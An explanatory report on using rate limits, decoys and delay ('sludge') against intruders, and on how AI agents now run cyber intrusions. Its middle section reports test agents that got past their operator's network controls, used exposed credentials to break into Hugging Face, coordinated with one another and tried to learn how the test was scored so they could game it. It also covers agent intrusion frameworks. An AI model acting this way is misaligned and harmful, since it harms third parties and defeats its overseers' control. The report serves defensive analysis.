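# Rate limits and deliberate friction against AI agents that run cyber intrusions

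## What is the sludge strategy, and why did it work on human intruders?

In computer security, sludge is friction that a defender deliberately adds to make an attacker spend more time, money or effort to reach a goal. Most security measures are meant to keep intruders out or remove them as fast as possible. Defenders who use the sludge strategy assume that some intruders will get in anyway, and try to make their work slow and expensive. Locking an account after a few wrong passwords adds a little sludge, while a fake database adds more because an intruder may spend an afternoon on it before realizing that it holds nothing of value.

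The sludge strategy was proposed with human intruders in mind, but AI agents have since begun to carry out intrusions too. An AI agent is a language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT or Claude, that works in a loop: it chooses an action, runs it with a tool, reads the result and chooses again. Its operator is the person or group that starts it and pays for it. An agent does not tire, and its operator can start more copies of it. Whether sludge works on agents therefore depends a good deal on why it worked on people. The evidence on that is thinner, and in one or two places odder, than a reader of the sludge papers would guess.

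### From nudge to sludge

The word "sludge" comes from behavioural economics. In *Nudge*, the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein used "choice architecture" to mean the way someone lays out other people's options. A nudge is a change in that layout that shifts behaviour in a predictable direction without forbidding anything or much changing economic incentives. Thaler's editorial *Nudge, not sludge* (2018) gives the example of satellite navigation, where the driver names a destination and the app offers routes, but the driver remains free to take a detour. An example from security is the coloured bar that shows a new user how weak a password is.

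Thaler used the word "sludge", or "nudging for evil", for choice architecture that makes good decisions harder. *Sludge Audits* (Sunstein, 2020) applies the word to excessive or unjustified friction, such as paperwork, that takes people's time or money and may frustrate or humiliate them. Common examples are a subscription that takes a minute to start but many steps to cancel, and a mail-in voucher that requires receipts people may not have kept.

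Sunstein also argues that sludge does more harm than the institutions behind it expect because of behavioural biases and "cognitive scarcity", which means roughly that people have limited attention. Someone can lose a benefit worth thousands over a form that takes twenty minutes to fill in, because they put it off, lose the envelope or give up on page three. On this account, sludge takes up people's time and then does further harm because of how they handle tedium. Much of what follows depends on how large that further harm is.

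In *Sludge and Ordeals*, Sunstein lists legitimate uses of friction, such as protecting privacy and rationing a benefit to those who most need it, though he finds most of these justifications more attractive in principle than in practice. Friction is easier to justify in security, because the person it hurts is someone the designer wants to hurt.

### Sludge for attackers

*Sludge for Good* (Dykstra, Shortridge and colleagues, 2022) made that reversal explicit. It proposes defences that use up as much of the attacker's time and other resources as possible while doing as little damage as possible to the victim. Josiah Dykstra and Jamie Met worked at the US National Security Agency (NSA), Kelly Shortridge at the cloud company Fastly, and Douglas Hough at the Johns Hopkins school of public health. They published a revised version under the same title at a Hawaii systems conference in 2025. They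 offer sludge as a supplement to ordinary security. Dykstra told TechTarget, for its article *Experts argue 'sludge' could muck up cyber attacks*, that system owners still need strong authentication, and that the effect probably depends more on the attacker and the kind of attack than on the number of measures.

The argument is that an intruder who spends an hour in one network can't spend that hour in another. Criminal groups may have quarterly revenue targets and state teams may have deadlines, so if enough time passes without a successful break-in, the business or the mission suffers, or the attackers move on to something else.

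Dykstra and colleagues distinguish four burdens on an attacker: time, money, information and psychological strain. Attackers spend money on tools, infrastructure and skilled staff. The ransomware group Trickbot reportedly put more than $20 million into its own growth in 2021, and by one estimate Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian centrifuges, cost its attackers $300 million. Information is what attackers must find out before acting, such as the victim's address for a fraudulent email. Defenders can make this harder by hiding things or by supplying so much material that attackers cannot decide what matters. The psychological strain includes frustration, confusion, stress, shame and discouragement. They also mention damage to an attacker's reputation, but concede that nobody has studied it properly.

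They also distinguish two ways of producing sludge. One is through authentic design features, which belong to the system and also serve its legitimate users, such as passwords, login approvals on a phone, or automatic logouts. A rate limit is a feature of this kind that caps how many requests or attempts one account, address or client may make in a given time. The 2022 paper recommends rate limits against automated attacks on APIs, the interfaces through which programs exchange data. Network throttling is similar, but it limits the speed at which data flows rather than the number of requests.

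Deception, by contrast, puts false things in the attacker's way. A decoy is a fake system, page, file or credential that legitimate users have no reason to touch, so any contact with it is suspicious. A honeypot is a fake system. A tarpit is a service that deliberately answers slowly to hold an attacker's connection. A decompression bomb is a compressed file that looks worth stealing but takes an enormous amount of time, disk space or memory to open. A honey-patch repairs a known flaw but pretends that the attack on it succeeded, and moves the attacker into a fake environment. None of this was common when Dykstra and colleagues wrote. They cite an internet survey by Morishita and colleagues (2019), which found about 19,000 honeypots, spread over 637 of the roughly 100,000 separately run networks that make up the internet.

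The table below gives their ten examples with the costs they assign to each.

| Technique | Kind | Cost to the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Login banners | Authentic | Money |
| Authentication | Authentic | Information, time |
| Decompression bombs | Deception | Money, time |
| Network throttling | Deception | Psychological, time |
| Perception of deception | Deception | Psychological, time |
| Unchangeable, short-lived servers | Deception | Information, money, psychological, time |
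| Deception environment | Deception | Information, psychological, time |
| Exposing tools or infrastructure | Authentic | Money, psychological |
| Publicly naming attackers | Authentic | Psychological |
| Sanctions | Authentic | Money, psychological |

Techniques also range from light sludge, which produces little friction, to heavy sludge, which produces a lot. Login banners, the acceptable-use notices that a user must click away, are at the light end, and the authors doubt that they slow attackers at all. Sanctions and criminal indictments are among the heaviest, and only states can impose them. How much friction a technique produces also depends on whom it affects. For example, a rule that people must badge into the building before they can log in is light sludge for a company's staff but heavy sludge for an intruder abroad.

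The table lists throttling and short-lived servers as deception, but Dykstra and colleagues discuss both as authentic features in their text. Either label can be reasonable, because a slow connection is an authentic feature if the user knows about the limit, but a deception if an attacker mistakes it for a bad network and leaves.

As evidence that sludge works in practice, Dykstra and colleagues cite cases that nobody called sludge at the time. Before the French election of 2017, Emmanuel Macron's campaign planted false email accounts and documents to slow down Russian hackers. Forged emails did turn up in the later leak, but no official analysis of the effect ever appeared. In 2022 Rob Joyce, then head of cybersecurity at the NSA, reported that ransomware activity had fallen and credited sanctions with part of the fall. Dykstra and colleagues conclude from this that sludge had a desirable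 effect on ransomware. One official's partial explanation of a single decline is weak support for that conclusion, and experiments provide better evidence.

### Decoys against professional intruders

Kimberly Ferguson-Walter, a researcher at the NSA, was involved in most of the experiments. Most used red teamers, professionals whom organisations pay to break into their networks and find weak points. *Imposing a Cyber Penalty Against Attackers with Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, 2022) describes how the work began. A team of three attacked a working research network four times, about six months apart, while thinking aloud.

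In the first round, the three testers did not know that the network contained decoys. Decoys made up 19% of the machines but drew 83% of the attacks, because they looked like the most vulnerable targets. When the attacks failed, the testers suspected their own typing or their tools and did not raise the possibility that the machines were fake. In the second round they knew about the decoys and were more cautious, but still could not pick them out. In the third round the researchers told them the network had decoys when it had none. The testers spent a lot of time hunting for them, labelled several real machines as fake with great confidence, and never concluded that there were no decoys. Before the last round they read the decoy system's user guide, and then avoided detection, but only by going back to slower, older methods.

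These are useful anecdotes about three people, but there was no control group, and by the third round the testers had already learned that this network's owners played tricks.

Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues designed *The Tularosa Study* to fix both problems. It recruited more than 130 red teamers and independently varied two things: whether the network contained decoys, and whether participants were warned of possible deception. Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues (2021) analysed the first day in *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception*. They kept 123 of the 139 participants: 35 with neither decoys nor a warning, 28 with only a warning, 30 with only decoys and 30 with both. Each participant worked alone on an identical copy of a network with 50 real machines. In the decoy conditions, the researchers added 50 fake machines that responded to network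 scans almost like real ones but could not be breached. The warning was one vague sentence saying that there may be deception on the network.

Every participant who faced decoys set off a decoy alarm before breaking into any real machine. Participants with neither decoys nor a warning reported an average of 8.4 successful exploits, compared with 2.3 for those with decoys only and 1.9 for those with both. Thirteen people copied out valuable files on the networks without decoys and six did so on the networks with them, a difference that just missed statistical significance (p = 0.055).

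Psychology probably explains some of these results, but not all of them. The study's often-quoted finding is that 52% of the commands naming a network address named a decoy's. Half the machines were decoys, so an attacker who could not tell real from fake would have produced about the same figure without any emotional reaction. Ferguson-Walter acknowledges the related point that the decoy conditions gave participants twice as many targets to work through, which by itself slows an attacker. She replies, reasonably, that decoys work this way in real networks too.

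The best sign of a more human effect comes from the participants who met decoys without a warning. This group got 3,015 failure messages from EternalBlue, a well-known attack on Windows file sharing, while each of the other three groups got about 1,100. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues think the unwarned participants kept retrying a hopeless attack because they blamed themselves or their tools, much as the three testers had done. The difference was not statistically significant, so it is more an illustration of this explanation than support for it.

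*The Moonraker Study*, a second controlled experiment by Shade, Rogers and colleagues, had a similar main result. It placed the deception inside the computers and gave participants a specific theft to attempt. Fewer of those who faced deception finished the task, and Ferguson-Walter reports that those who did finish took longer. They spent 3.5 times as long trying to connect to decoys as on real machines, and they reported more confusion and surprise.

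### Is it enough to believe in a trap?

The most widely repeated claim from this research is that deception appeared to be effective even if the attacker merely believed it might be in use. Dykstra, Shortridge and colleagues make this claim in both versions of *Sludge for Good* and call it an unusually high return on investment. If they are right, a defender could skip the decoys and just warn attackers that there might be some.

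The Tularosa data do not establish that a warning hinders attackers when there are no decoys. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the 28 participants who got a warning but no decoys and the 35 who got neither. The warned group did report fewer exploits on average, 4.8 against 8.4, as expected. Some participants were also plainly affected. One who had never met a decoy complained of a day spent "going down rabbit holes that led me nowhere". The researchers suspect that their simulated network had too few of the ordinary faults that a suspicious attacker could mistake for traps. The effect may exist, but the evidence for it is a non-significant difference, some self-reports and the pilot's three testers.

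The warning seemed to matter when there were decoys behind it. Participants who had both the warning and decoys aimed attacks at about twice as many decoys as those who had decoys only (3.4 against 1.7 on average), apparently because many of them went looking for the deception. They also hit their first decoy after 12 minutes instead of 21. Only 25% of them tried to use a stolen administrator account, against 53% in the group with neither decoys nor warning. One participant who correctly spotted some decoys also mistook several real machines for fakes, and reported that "every machine I came across seemed like it could be a honeypot". These results cut against the common assumption that deception must stay secret to work, but they don't show that a warning works without decoys.

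All these participants were American professionals who had one working day, no live defender watching them and no risk of prison. Criminals and state hackers may behave differently, as Ferguson-Walter acknowledges.

### Fatigue and frustration

If sludge has an extra effect on humans, it should show up in how intruders feel. Ferguson-Walter, Gutzwiller and colleagues (2021), in *Oppositional Human Factors in Cybersecurity*, used open-ended survey answers from Tularosa to identify factors that put attackers in a bad mood. Gutzwiller, Gilbert and colleagues (2023), in *Frustration, Confusion, Surprise, Confidence, And Self-Doubt*, analyzed participants' end-of-day ratings of those five states. Neither paper shows that attackers did worse because of their mood. A red teamer whose attacks all fail has good reason to feel frustrated, and attacks on a decoy would fail whatever the attacker's mood.

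The evidence on fatigue comes from people who break into networks for a government. In *Cyber Operations Stress Survey (COSS)*, Dykstra and Paul (2018) collected 361 questionnaires from 126 NSA operators (people at keyboards, not the operators of AI agents) at four sites, who filled in one part before an operation and one part after. Operations lasted 5.1 hours on average. Fatigue rose by 16% of the length of a 20-point scale, and frustration by 12%. Fatigue went from about 6.2 to about 9.5 points, roughly from fresh towards a little tired.

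Dykstra and colleagues cite this survey for the finding that operations longer than five hours significantly affected fatigue and frustration. In the slides for their talk *Understanding Cognitive Stress in Tactical Cyber Operations*, Paul and Dykstra write that fatigue and frustration "begin to compound after 5 hours". Longer operations were more tiring, frustrating and demanding, but their length had practically no correlation (0.03) with how well the operators thought they had performed. Paul and Dykstra comment that operators always pull through, "but at what cost?"

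That is a fair question for an employer. Paul and Dykstra, in *Understanding Operator Fatigue, Frustration, and Cognitive Workload in Tactical Cybersecurity Operations*, connect this kind of work with errors and burnout, and a group that burns out its hackers will eventually run short of them. The survey is weaker support for a defender who wants to stop an intrusion in progress. Its ratings are self-reports from people in a workplace where, according to the slides, failure is not an option, so they may overstate performance. Nobody in the survey faced deliberate sludge. The survey shows that long operations wear people down, but other evidence is needed to show that wearing intruders down makes their intrusions fail.

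### The attacker that was a script

Both sludge papers also mention an experiment on delay. According to Dykstra and colleagues' summary, slowing down network packets raised the attacker's mean run time from 243 to 688 seconds and lowered the attacker's success. Because the experiment appears among studies of frustrated red teamers, readers will naturally assume that the attacker was a person.

*Towards Self-Adaptive Cyber Deception for Defense* (Landsborough, Carpenter and colleagues, 2021) tested its system on an automated, scripted attack with no human attacker, run 100 times in each of four conditions. The script started with a foothold in a small network. It had to break into one of two Windows computers, find the credentials for a database server there, and copy out about five gigabytes of data.

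| Condition | Successful thefts out of 100 | Mean run time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| No decoys | 100 | 250 |
| Decoys that never change | 42 | 243 |
| Decoys plus delay | 40 | 688 |
| Decoys plus cut connections | 11 | 150 |

The 243 seconds is the time for runs with unchanging decoys. The control runs, which had no defence, took 250. Treating the 243 seconds as the control hardly changes the size of the delay, which is a factor of about 2.8 either way, but it obscures why fewer thefts succeeded. Adding decoys cut the thefts from 100 to 42, and adding delay on top of the decoys cut them only from 42 to 40. Landsborough and colleagues say that the delay tactics do not ultimately stop the attacker, and that they did not expect them to. Cutting the attacker's connections stopped most of the thefts, and those runs were also the shortest.

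The 688-second mean depends on a cutoff that the experimenters chose. The system added latency mainly to traffic with the decoys, and they had the script give up on an unresponsive computer after 600 seconds so that the runs would finish in reasonable time. Without that cutoff, they note, a single run could have lasted hours or days. They add that an attacker who knew about the tactic would do best to become less patient, dropping a slow machine quickly and trying another.

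This is in some ways the most useful of the old experiments for understanding AI agents, because the attacker was a script and could not get frustrated. Decoys still defeated it more than half the time, and delay nearly tripled its run time. But the delay added only a little over seven minutes per run, which the computer spent waiting.

### What needs a human mind

Fatigue, frustration, self-doubt and burnout work only on a human mind. The same is true of the extra burden that Sunstein attributes to scarce attention, at least in the form he describes.

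False information works on any attacker that has to learn about a network by looking at it, because the defender controls part of what the attacker sees. The clearest example is the script that chose two decoys and attacked them. *Towards Causal Models for Adversary Distractions* (Alford and Applebaum, 2021) found that decoys could slow the decisions of automated software that imitates an attacker, though how much depended greatly on the kind of decoy. Alford and Applebaum warned that defenders may need different strategies against computer agents than against people. Landsborough and colleagues likewise noticed that some tactics worked differently depending on whether a human or a program was in control.

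Delays that make an attack unprofitable don't depend on discouraging a person either. Dykstra and colleagues cite work by Li and colleagues (2022), who injected delays into illicit cryptocurrency mining on platforms that build software automatically. The delays made the mining unprofitable and had only a small effect on honest users.

By this classification, the strategy looks robust on paper. Seven of the ten techniques in Dykstra and colleagues' table impose a psychological cost, but only one, publicly naming the attacker, imposes no other kind. The other nine would still impose some cost without the psychological effect.

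A delay lasts as long for a script as for a person, but it burdens the person more. A human intruder who waits an hour loses an hour of skilled work and probably some patience, while the owner of a waiting script is free to do other things. The older literature could treat time as a single burden because a human intruder mostly waits, works and concentrates at the same time.

With an AI agent, friction can burden the operator in three separate ways. The waiting loss is what the operator loses from a delay while the agent does nothing. The inference cost is what the operator pays for the text that the model reads and writes, which providers count in tokens, units of text usually somewhat shorter than a word. The attention demand is the human time that an intrusion still takes, for instance to choose targets, approve steps or repair a failed run. An agent typically also works within a budget,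 a limit on tokens, money, time or tool calls. A tool call is one action outside the model, such as sending a web request or running a command.

The same piece of sludge can affect the three very differently. A tarpit that holds a connection open for an hour makes the agent wait that long, but uses perhaps one tool call and hardly any tokens. A decoy server full of plausible documents may cause almost no delay, but an agent that reads them all runs up a token bill. An obstacle that leaves the agent stuck until somebody steps in brings back a human, who can get tired and frustrated.

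Dykstra and colleagues recognized that sludge depends on the attacker being human, even if they did not have AI agents in mind. In 2022 they called it "an effect against the human nature of the attacker", and in 2025 they repeated the idea but changed the wording to "a challenge". They conceded that sludge will not stop a dedicated attacker with the resources to persist and adapt, but were reassured that persistent attackers "are still human". When an AI agent does the persisting, that reassurance applies only to the work its operator still does by hand. The open questions are how much of the work that is, and how much time and money the waiting and the tokens take when there is no person to tire out.

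## How do AI agents run intrusions, and where is human attention still needed?

An operator can use an AI agent for one step of an intrusion, such as searching stolen files for passwords, or give it a goal and leave the rest to it. Bigger operations use many agents at once inside a framework, which is software that splits the goal into tasks, assigns them to separate agents and passes the results between them.

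Human involvement varies widely. Some operators supervise the agents and make the important decisions. Others may launch many runs and read only the results. Sometimes an agent breaks into a system without anyone ordering an attack. The best-documented intrusion by AI agents was of this last kind. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Both companies and a team of outside researchers have published their findings.

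### An intrusion that nobody ordered

The operator was OpenAI, which was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI writes in its technical report that it had disabled some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. An unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent did most of what followed. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, also took part.

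The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved. Some of these were probably impossible, and agents stuck on them began looking for ways to cheat. Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, later read the agents' messages and reasoning at OpenAI's offices. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), traces the attack to the evening of 8 July, when one agent with an impossible task left a request for help in a store of software packages that all the agents shared. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but within a few hours more than 50 of them were using the store as a message board.

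On 9 July an agent got past OpenAI's network controls and reached the internet. The next day another agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed in public and posted them on a message board the agents shared. Early on Saturday 11 July, an agent found a way to read private data from a Hugging Face server, and hundreds of agents dropped their other projects to join in. By that afternoon they were running their own commands on Hugging Face's machines. According to OpenAI, they went from a foothold on one machine to administrator-level access across several clusters in less than 13 hours. They also downloaded four private code repositories before Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July. About 1,200 agents used the message board during those days, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

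The investigators disagree about the agents' motive. Hugging Face inferred that the agents wanted to steal the test's answers, and OpenAI also describes them as looking for solutions online. Wijk and colleagues think most of the agents wanted to learn how the test was scored so they could fool the scoring program. Their explanation seems better, because many of the agents had already concluded that their tasks had no solution to steal.

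On either account, nobody at OpenAI chose the target, approved a step or waited for a result. Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, when it still didn't know which model had attacked it. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, a week after the attack had ended. OpenAI's agents had used other people's Hugging Face accounts before. According to OpenAI, on 26 May agents doing unrelated work found six exposed user credentials and used them to create a repository on the site.

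### Under three actions a minute

Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions by the agents. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's timeline, which runs from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July. The agents therefore averaged 2.7 actions a minute. A skilled person with a few scripts could keep up that pace for an hour or two, but no one could do so for 108 hours, through a weekend, with most of the attempts failing.

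The rate varied a lot around this average. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* lists 1,135 actions on 10 July, less than one a minute, and 7,677 on 11 July, more than five a minute.

It also gives a misleading picture of one tireless attacker. Hugging Face's timeline refers to "the agent", but if about 700 agents took part, each accounts for only about 25 of the recovered actions on average. The true average must be higher, because Hugging Face worked from logs on a single machine that the agents had hijacked as a base. Still, it was the group that kept the intrusion going, because when one agent's run ended, the others still had the notes and credentials it had posted.

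Fortune (2026) reports that Hugging Face told readers of its timeline that most of the 17,600 actions "failed" and "went nowhere". Repeated failure frustrated the professional testers in the decoy experiments, but OpenAI found that its models "rarely 'gave up'" on any task in the test.

Failure even seems to have contributed to the attack. The longer an agent could work on its task, the more likely it was to probe its surroundings and end up on the message board. The tasks that no model has solved made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed there. This counts against the sludge strategy, which relies on repeated failure to make intruders quit. An agent like this may respond to an obstacle by trying routes that the defender never thought to block. Other models may behave differently, because OpenAI had trained this one for persistence and gave some agents far more tokens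 to reason with than its customers can get.

The attack lost force because a large share of the agents stopped at about the same moment, around the start of 12 July, not because they tired. Those that stopped included every central coordinator that Wijk and colleagues had identified, and they don't know why those runs ended. By noze's figures, the agents took about half as many actions that day as the day before. The agents had also found little about the scoring, which gave the remaining ones less reason to continue.

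The agents did much of the managing that a human team leader would otherwise have done. While it was active, one agent sent roughly a tenth of all the work assignments on the board. Some recruited agents that had little budget left and pressed them to run experiments that would probably ruin the recruits' own tasks. The group also developed words such as HOLD and STOP to keep agents out of each other's way, but this worked only some of the time, and agents still duplicated work and got into conflicts. Wijk and colleagues can't say how much the coordination helped and how much it distracted. Managing hundreds of agents uses tokens, just as hacking does, so the extra inference offsets part of what an operator saves on human attention.

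The defenders were short of human attention. On 27 June a monitoring tool had alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity by agents in an earlier run of the same test. Staff traced it to the test and advised that there was no need to stop the run. The agents' attack on Hugging Face was heaviest over a weekend, and the company afterwards changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. It used AI to analyze the attackers' logs, which it says took hours instead of the usual days. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 worth of model access, which OpenAI provided free, in six days of investigation. They still had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

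### Operators who supervise

Criminals and state groups choose their targets, and in the earlier cases they also stayed involved in the work. In November 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, disclosed a campaign by a state-backed group it calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 targets. The security company Bricklayer, summarizing Anthropic's findings, writes that the AI made most of the tactical decisions and carried them out, from searching for weaknesses to collecting data. People still directed the campaign and approved steps in it.

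The security site Helixar counts an average of four to six human decisions per operation in intrusions of this type. They include picking the target, choosing how to get in, deciding what to steal first, reviewing the output and deciding when to leave. The agent does everything in between. If each decision took 15 minutes, which is only a guess, one person could run several intrusions in a working day.

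AI Era's *Mexican Government Multi-Agency AI-Assisted Breach (Gambit Security, Feb 2026)* describes one person who used two AI platforms to attack nine Mexican government bodies. The campaign would previously have needed a team. It still took around seven weeks, probably in part because one person had limited hours to run both platforms and manage nine targets.

The hands-on work has shrunk a lot since then, as a ransomware case shows. *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack*, by Unit 42, an investigations team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes an attacker whose agents mapped a company's network, collected passwords from its code and took control of its administrator accounts in less than ten hours. Unit 42 estimates that the same work would take several teams of human testers about two weeks.

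Part of that gap comes from the time human testers spend sleeping or otherwise off work. The agents were about 34 times as fast if all 336 hours in two weeks are counted, but about eight times as fast if each tester worked eight hours a day, five days a week, for a total of 80 hours. The comparison is rough because Unit 42 doesn't explain how it arrived at two weeks, and because several teams working for two weeks put in many more than 80 hours of labour.

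The attacker in this case set the objectives and made what Unit 42 calls the consequential decisions. The attacker also had to negotiate afterwards, and told Unit 42 during those negotiations that they had used several advanced AI models and purpose-built attack frameworks. The agents tried to plant a backdoor in the files that configure the company's cloud systems, but a control that blocks unapproved code changes stopped them.

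The agents also stole access to the victim's own AI services and used them for later steps, so the victim paid at least part of the inference cost from then on. A defender who hopes to run up an attacker's token bill first has to make sure they won't be paying it themselves.

### Operators who launch many runs

By March 2026, Microsoft (2026) had seen attackers experiment with agents but not use them at scale. It thought unreliability and operational risk were holding them back. That changed within months, largely because of ARTEX, a free framework that a developer released in July for authorized security testing. Attackers were using it by August, according to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026). The developer withdrew it on 8 October, but copies kept circulating, and in early November researchers could see more than 1,600 ARTEX control consoles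 on the open internet.

A user of ARTEX states a goal in ordinary language, and the framework turns it into commands for a group of agents. The FBI writes that the framework needs "minimal human interaction beyond initial objective setting", and that people with little technical skill can use it against several targets at once. Some intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours.

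The largest campaign on record hit more than 200 organizations in at least 14 countries over 11 days in October. The security company CrowdStrike attributed it to VAPOR PANDA, a group with links to China. *ARTEX at Scale* (Trent, 2026), which summarizes CrowdStrike's findings, describes a human operator who directed a hierarchy of agents. The agents shared what they learned, switched to another path when blocked, and avoided machines that ran security monitoring software.

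Over the eleven days, one person working without sleep would have had less than 80 minutes for each organization, or less than 55 with eight hours' sleep a night. The group has been active since 2021 and presumably has more than one member, and CrowdStrike's figure counts organizations that the agents attacked, which may be many more than they got into. Even so, nobody can have followed most of those attacks closely.

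Clear examples of operators who read only the results are hard to find. The FBI's phrase describes what ARTEX allows, which may differ from what its users do, and a person was still directing the VAPOR PANDA campaign. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) reports that several state-linked groups use the framework to speed up work they already did, such as mapping networks and attacking passwords. The closest example is a July 2026 campaign that researchers called near-autonomous. According to Paubox, citing The Register, agents working for suspected state-linked operators compromised 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records in four days.

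Many operators probably do something in between. Palo Alto Networks' *Incident Response Report* (2026) says that "operator time is less of a constraint" because attackers can try hundreds of targets in parallel and then concentrate on those that look weak. When operators work this way, friction at the edge of a network mostly affects agents that nobody is watching, and a person gets involved once an agent has found something worth a closer look.

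### What ran short

The scarcest resource an attack depends on limits its speed, so friction slows the attack most when it uses up that resource. None of these investigations measured how scarce each resource was, so the last column of the table is an inference from what they describe.

| Case | What people did during the attack | What was probably scarce |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002, 2025 | Directed it and approved steps | Human approvals, access to the model |
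| Mexican government bodies | One person ran the campaign | That person's time |
| Unit 42's ransomware case | Set goals and made consequential decisions | Human decisions |
| VAPOR PANDA with ARTEX | Directed many agents at once | Human direction, machines without monitoring |
| Hugging Face | Nothing | Working accounts, running time |

Models have become easier to access. GTG-1002 depended on a model whose maker could and did observe the campaign. The ARTEX users that the FBI studied mostly chose small Chinese models from DeepSeek, which were capable enough, fairly cheap and showed no sign of refusing when users presented the work as security testing. VAPOR PANDA's agents could use about 1.4 billion input tokens on planning alone in a single intrusion, which suggests that tokens were not scarce.

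Accounts can still be a bottleneck. The Hugging Face attackers tried to register accounts, but OpenAI has seen no evidence that any attempt succeeded. They had to rely on credentials that other people had exposed. A per-account rate limit slows hundreds of agents more when they share a handful of accounts than when each has its own.

Time before discovery matters in almost every case, but agents let attackers do more with it. Decipher's *The Age of AI Framework Intrusions is Here* (2026) describes a breach of an internet provider by attackers using CyberStrikeAI, another framework. The attackers were querying subscriber records seven minutes after the first command that Microsoft's investigators could recover, and had spread to three more servers after 13 minutes. The defenders contained the intrusion within a few hours, which would have been quick against human attackers.

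### Where attention is still a limit

AI agents have mostly removed fatigue from the middle of an intrusion, where an attacker tries things, fails and tries again. A few seconds of friction no longer wears anyone down if the agent can correct for it by itself. In the internet provider's case, an agent failed to get an answer from a database service, raised its own time limit from six seconds to eight, and retried. A human intruder would have had to notice the failure, guess at the cause and change the setting. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026) lists such rapid changes to failed requests among the common signs of an agent.

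Agents also take some precautions themselves. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical report, told Fortune that the agents sent every potentially destructive command to the company's cloud systems in a mode that only simulates the result. One reason to have a person approve each step is to prevent clumsy damage that would expose the intrusion. If agents reliably simulate risky steps without being asked, operators have less need to approve them, though one incident is weak evidence that agents do this reliably.

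People are still needed at the start and end of an intrusion. They choose the targets, then judge what the stolen material is worth and turn it into money or intelligence. They also negotiate ransoms with victims who may stall. Agents may take over parts of this work, but operators have kept control of it in the cases so far. An operator running 200 intrusions in parallel has more of these decisions to make than one running three, and far less patience for each set of results.

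So sludge that tires or discourages people can still work against a supervised attack, provided that the obstacle reaches the supervisor. A slow login page won't reach the supervisor, but a discovery that the agent can't interpret might, as might a choice that risks exposing the whole operation. If the operator only skims the results, the same obstacle may just make the run one of many failures. That protects the targeted network but doesn't tire or discourage the operator.

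Defenders can't deter an attack that nobody ordered. OpenAI didn't know that its agents were breaking into Hugging Face, so it could not judge whether the attack was worthwhile. An operator can make such attacks rarer beforehand through how it sets up its agents. OpenAI later found that its models were over a hundred times less likely to attack infrastructure in this test when they ran with the instructions and software that it uses for ChatGPT. Defenders have no influence over that setup, so they can only outlast the agents' budgets or lock them out.

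## What does an hour of delay cost the operator of an AI agent?

An hour of delay costs a human intruder an hour of work. What it costs the operator of an unattended AI agent is less obvious. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Token Economics for LLM Agents*, give a formula that helps to put a price on it. They had ordinary uses of agents in mind, but the formula fits an intrusion just as well:

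effective price of a token = P + w × τ

P is what the user pays the provider for the token, τ (tau) is the delay in getting it, and w is the value of the time that passes, which He and colleagues define as the wage of human labour. This labour includes the time and concentration that people spend taking part in the agent's work.

The second term can easily be larger than the first. Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest generally available model, costs $40 per million output tokens. At an assumed 50 tokens a second, it takes 5.6 hours to write a million. If a specialist whose time is worth $50 an hour watches throughout, the waiting adds $278 to the $40. If the specialist goes home for the night, w is zero and the total is $40. A defender who stalls the agent for another 5.6 hours therefore adds $278 to the operator's costs if the specialist is watching, but nothing if the specialist has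 gone home.

The cost of human time disappears only if nobody is waiting. An operator who checks the screen every ten minutes still loses some working time, and one who has promised stolen data to a buyer by Friday may lose the sale. Rented hardware also costs money while it sits idle, which He and colleagues count separately from human time. An unattended hour of delay therefore still costs the operator a little, and the amount depends on the machine, the tokens and the deadline.

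### Economic Denial Security

*Security Without Detection* (Singh, Roy and Pushkala, 2025) gives the cost of delay in dollars. It proposes a defence called Economic Denial Security for small networked devices, such as sensors, that lack the memory to run software that detects attacks. A gateway in front of the devices makes requests expensive without first identifying which come from an attacker. It makes the sender's computer solve a puzzle (proof-of-work), mixes decoys in with the real resources, adds delays, and pads its replies with useless data. Known devices can skip the puzzles by showing a certificate.

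Singh and colleagues give the attacker's total cost as:

C = N(1 + ρ) × [2^(d−1) × c_hash + δ × V_time] × γ

| Symbol | Meaning | Baseline value |
|---|---|---|
| N | Number of attempts the attacker makes | 10,000 |
| ρ (rho) | Decoys added for each real resource | 0.3 |
| d | Difficulty of the puzzle; each step up doubles the work | 20 |
| c_hash | Cost of one guess at the puzzle's answer | $4.7 × 10⁻¹¹ |
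| δ (delta) | Delay for each interaction | 8 seconds |
| V_time | Value of the attacker's time | $50 an hour |
| γ (gamma) | Multiplier for padded replies | 1.5, though their cost sum omits it |

N(1 + ρ) is the number of interactions, which the decoys raise from 10,000 to 13,000. The square brackets hold the cost of one interaction, which comes from solving a puzzle and waiting through a delay. V_time plays the same role as w in the token formula, and Singh and colleagues take their $50 figure from what criminals charge for hacking as a service.

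Singh and colleagues count 2¹⁹ guesses, or 524,288, for a puzzle of difficulty 20. Those guesses cost about 0.0025 cents, or 32 cents for 13,000 puzzles. The delays add up to 104,000 seconds, or 28.9 hours, which cost $1,444 at $50 an hour. The attacker's total is about $1,445 without γ, which Singh and colleagues also leave out of their sum.

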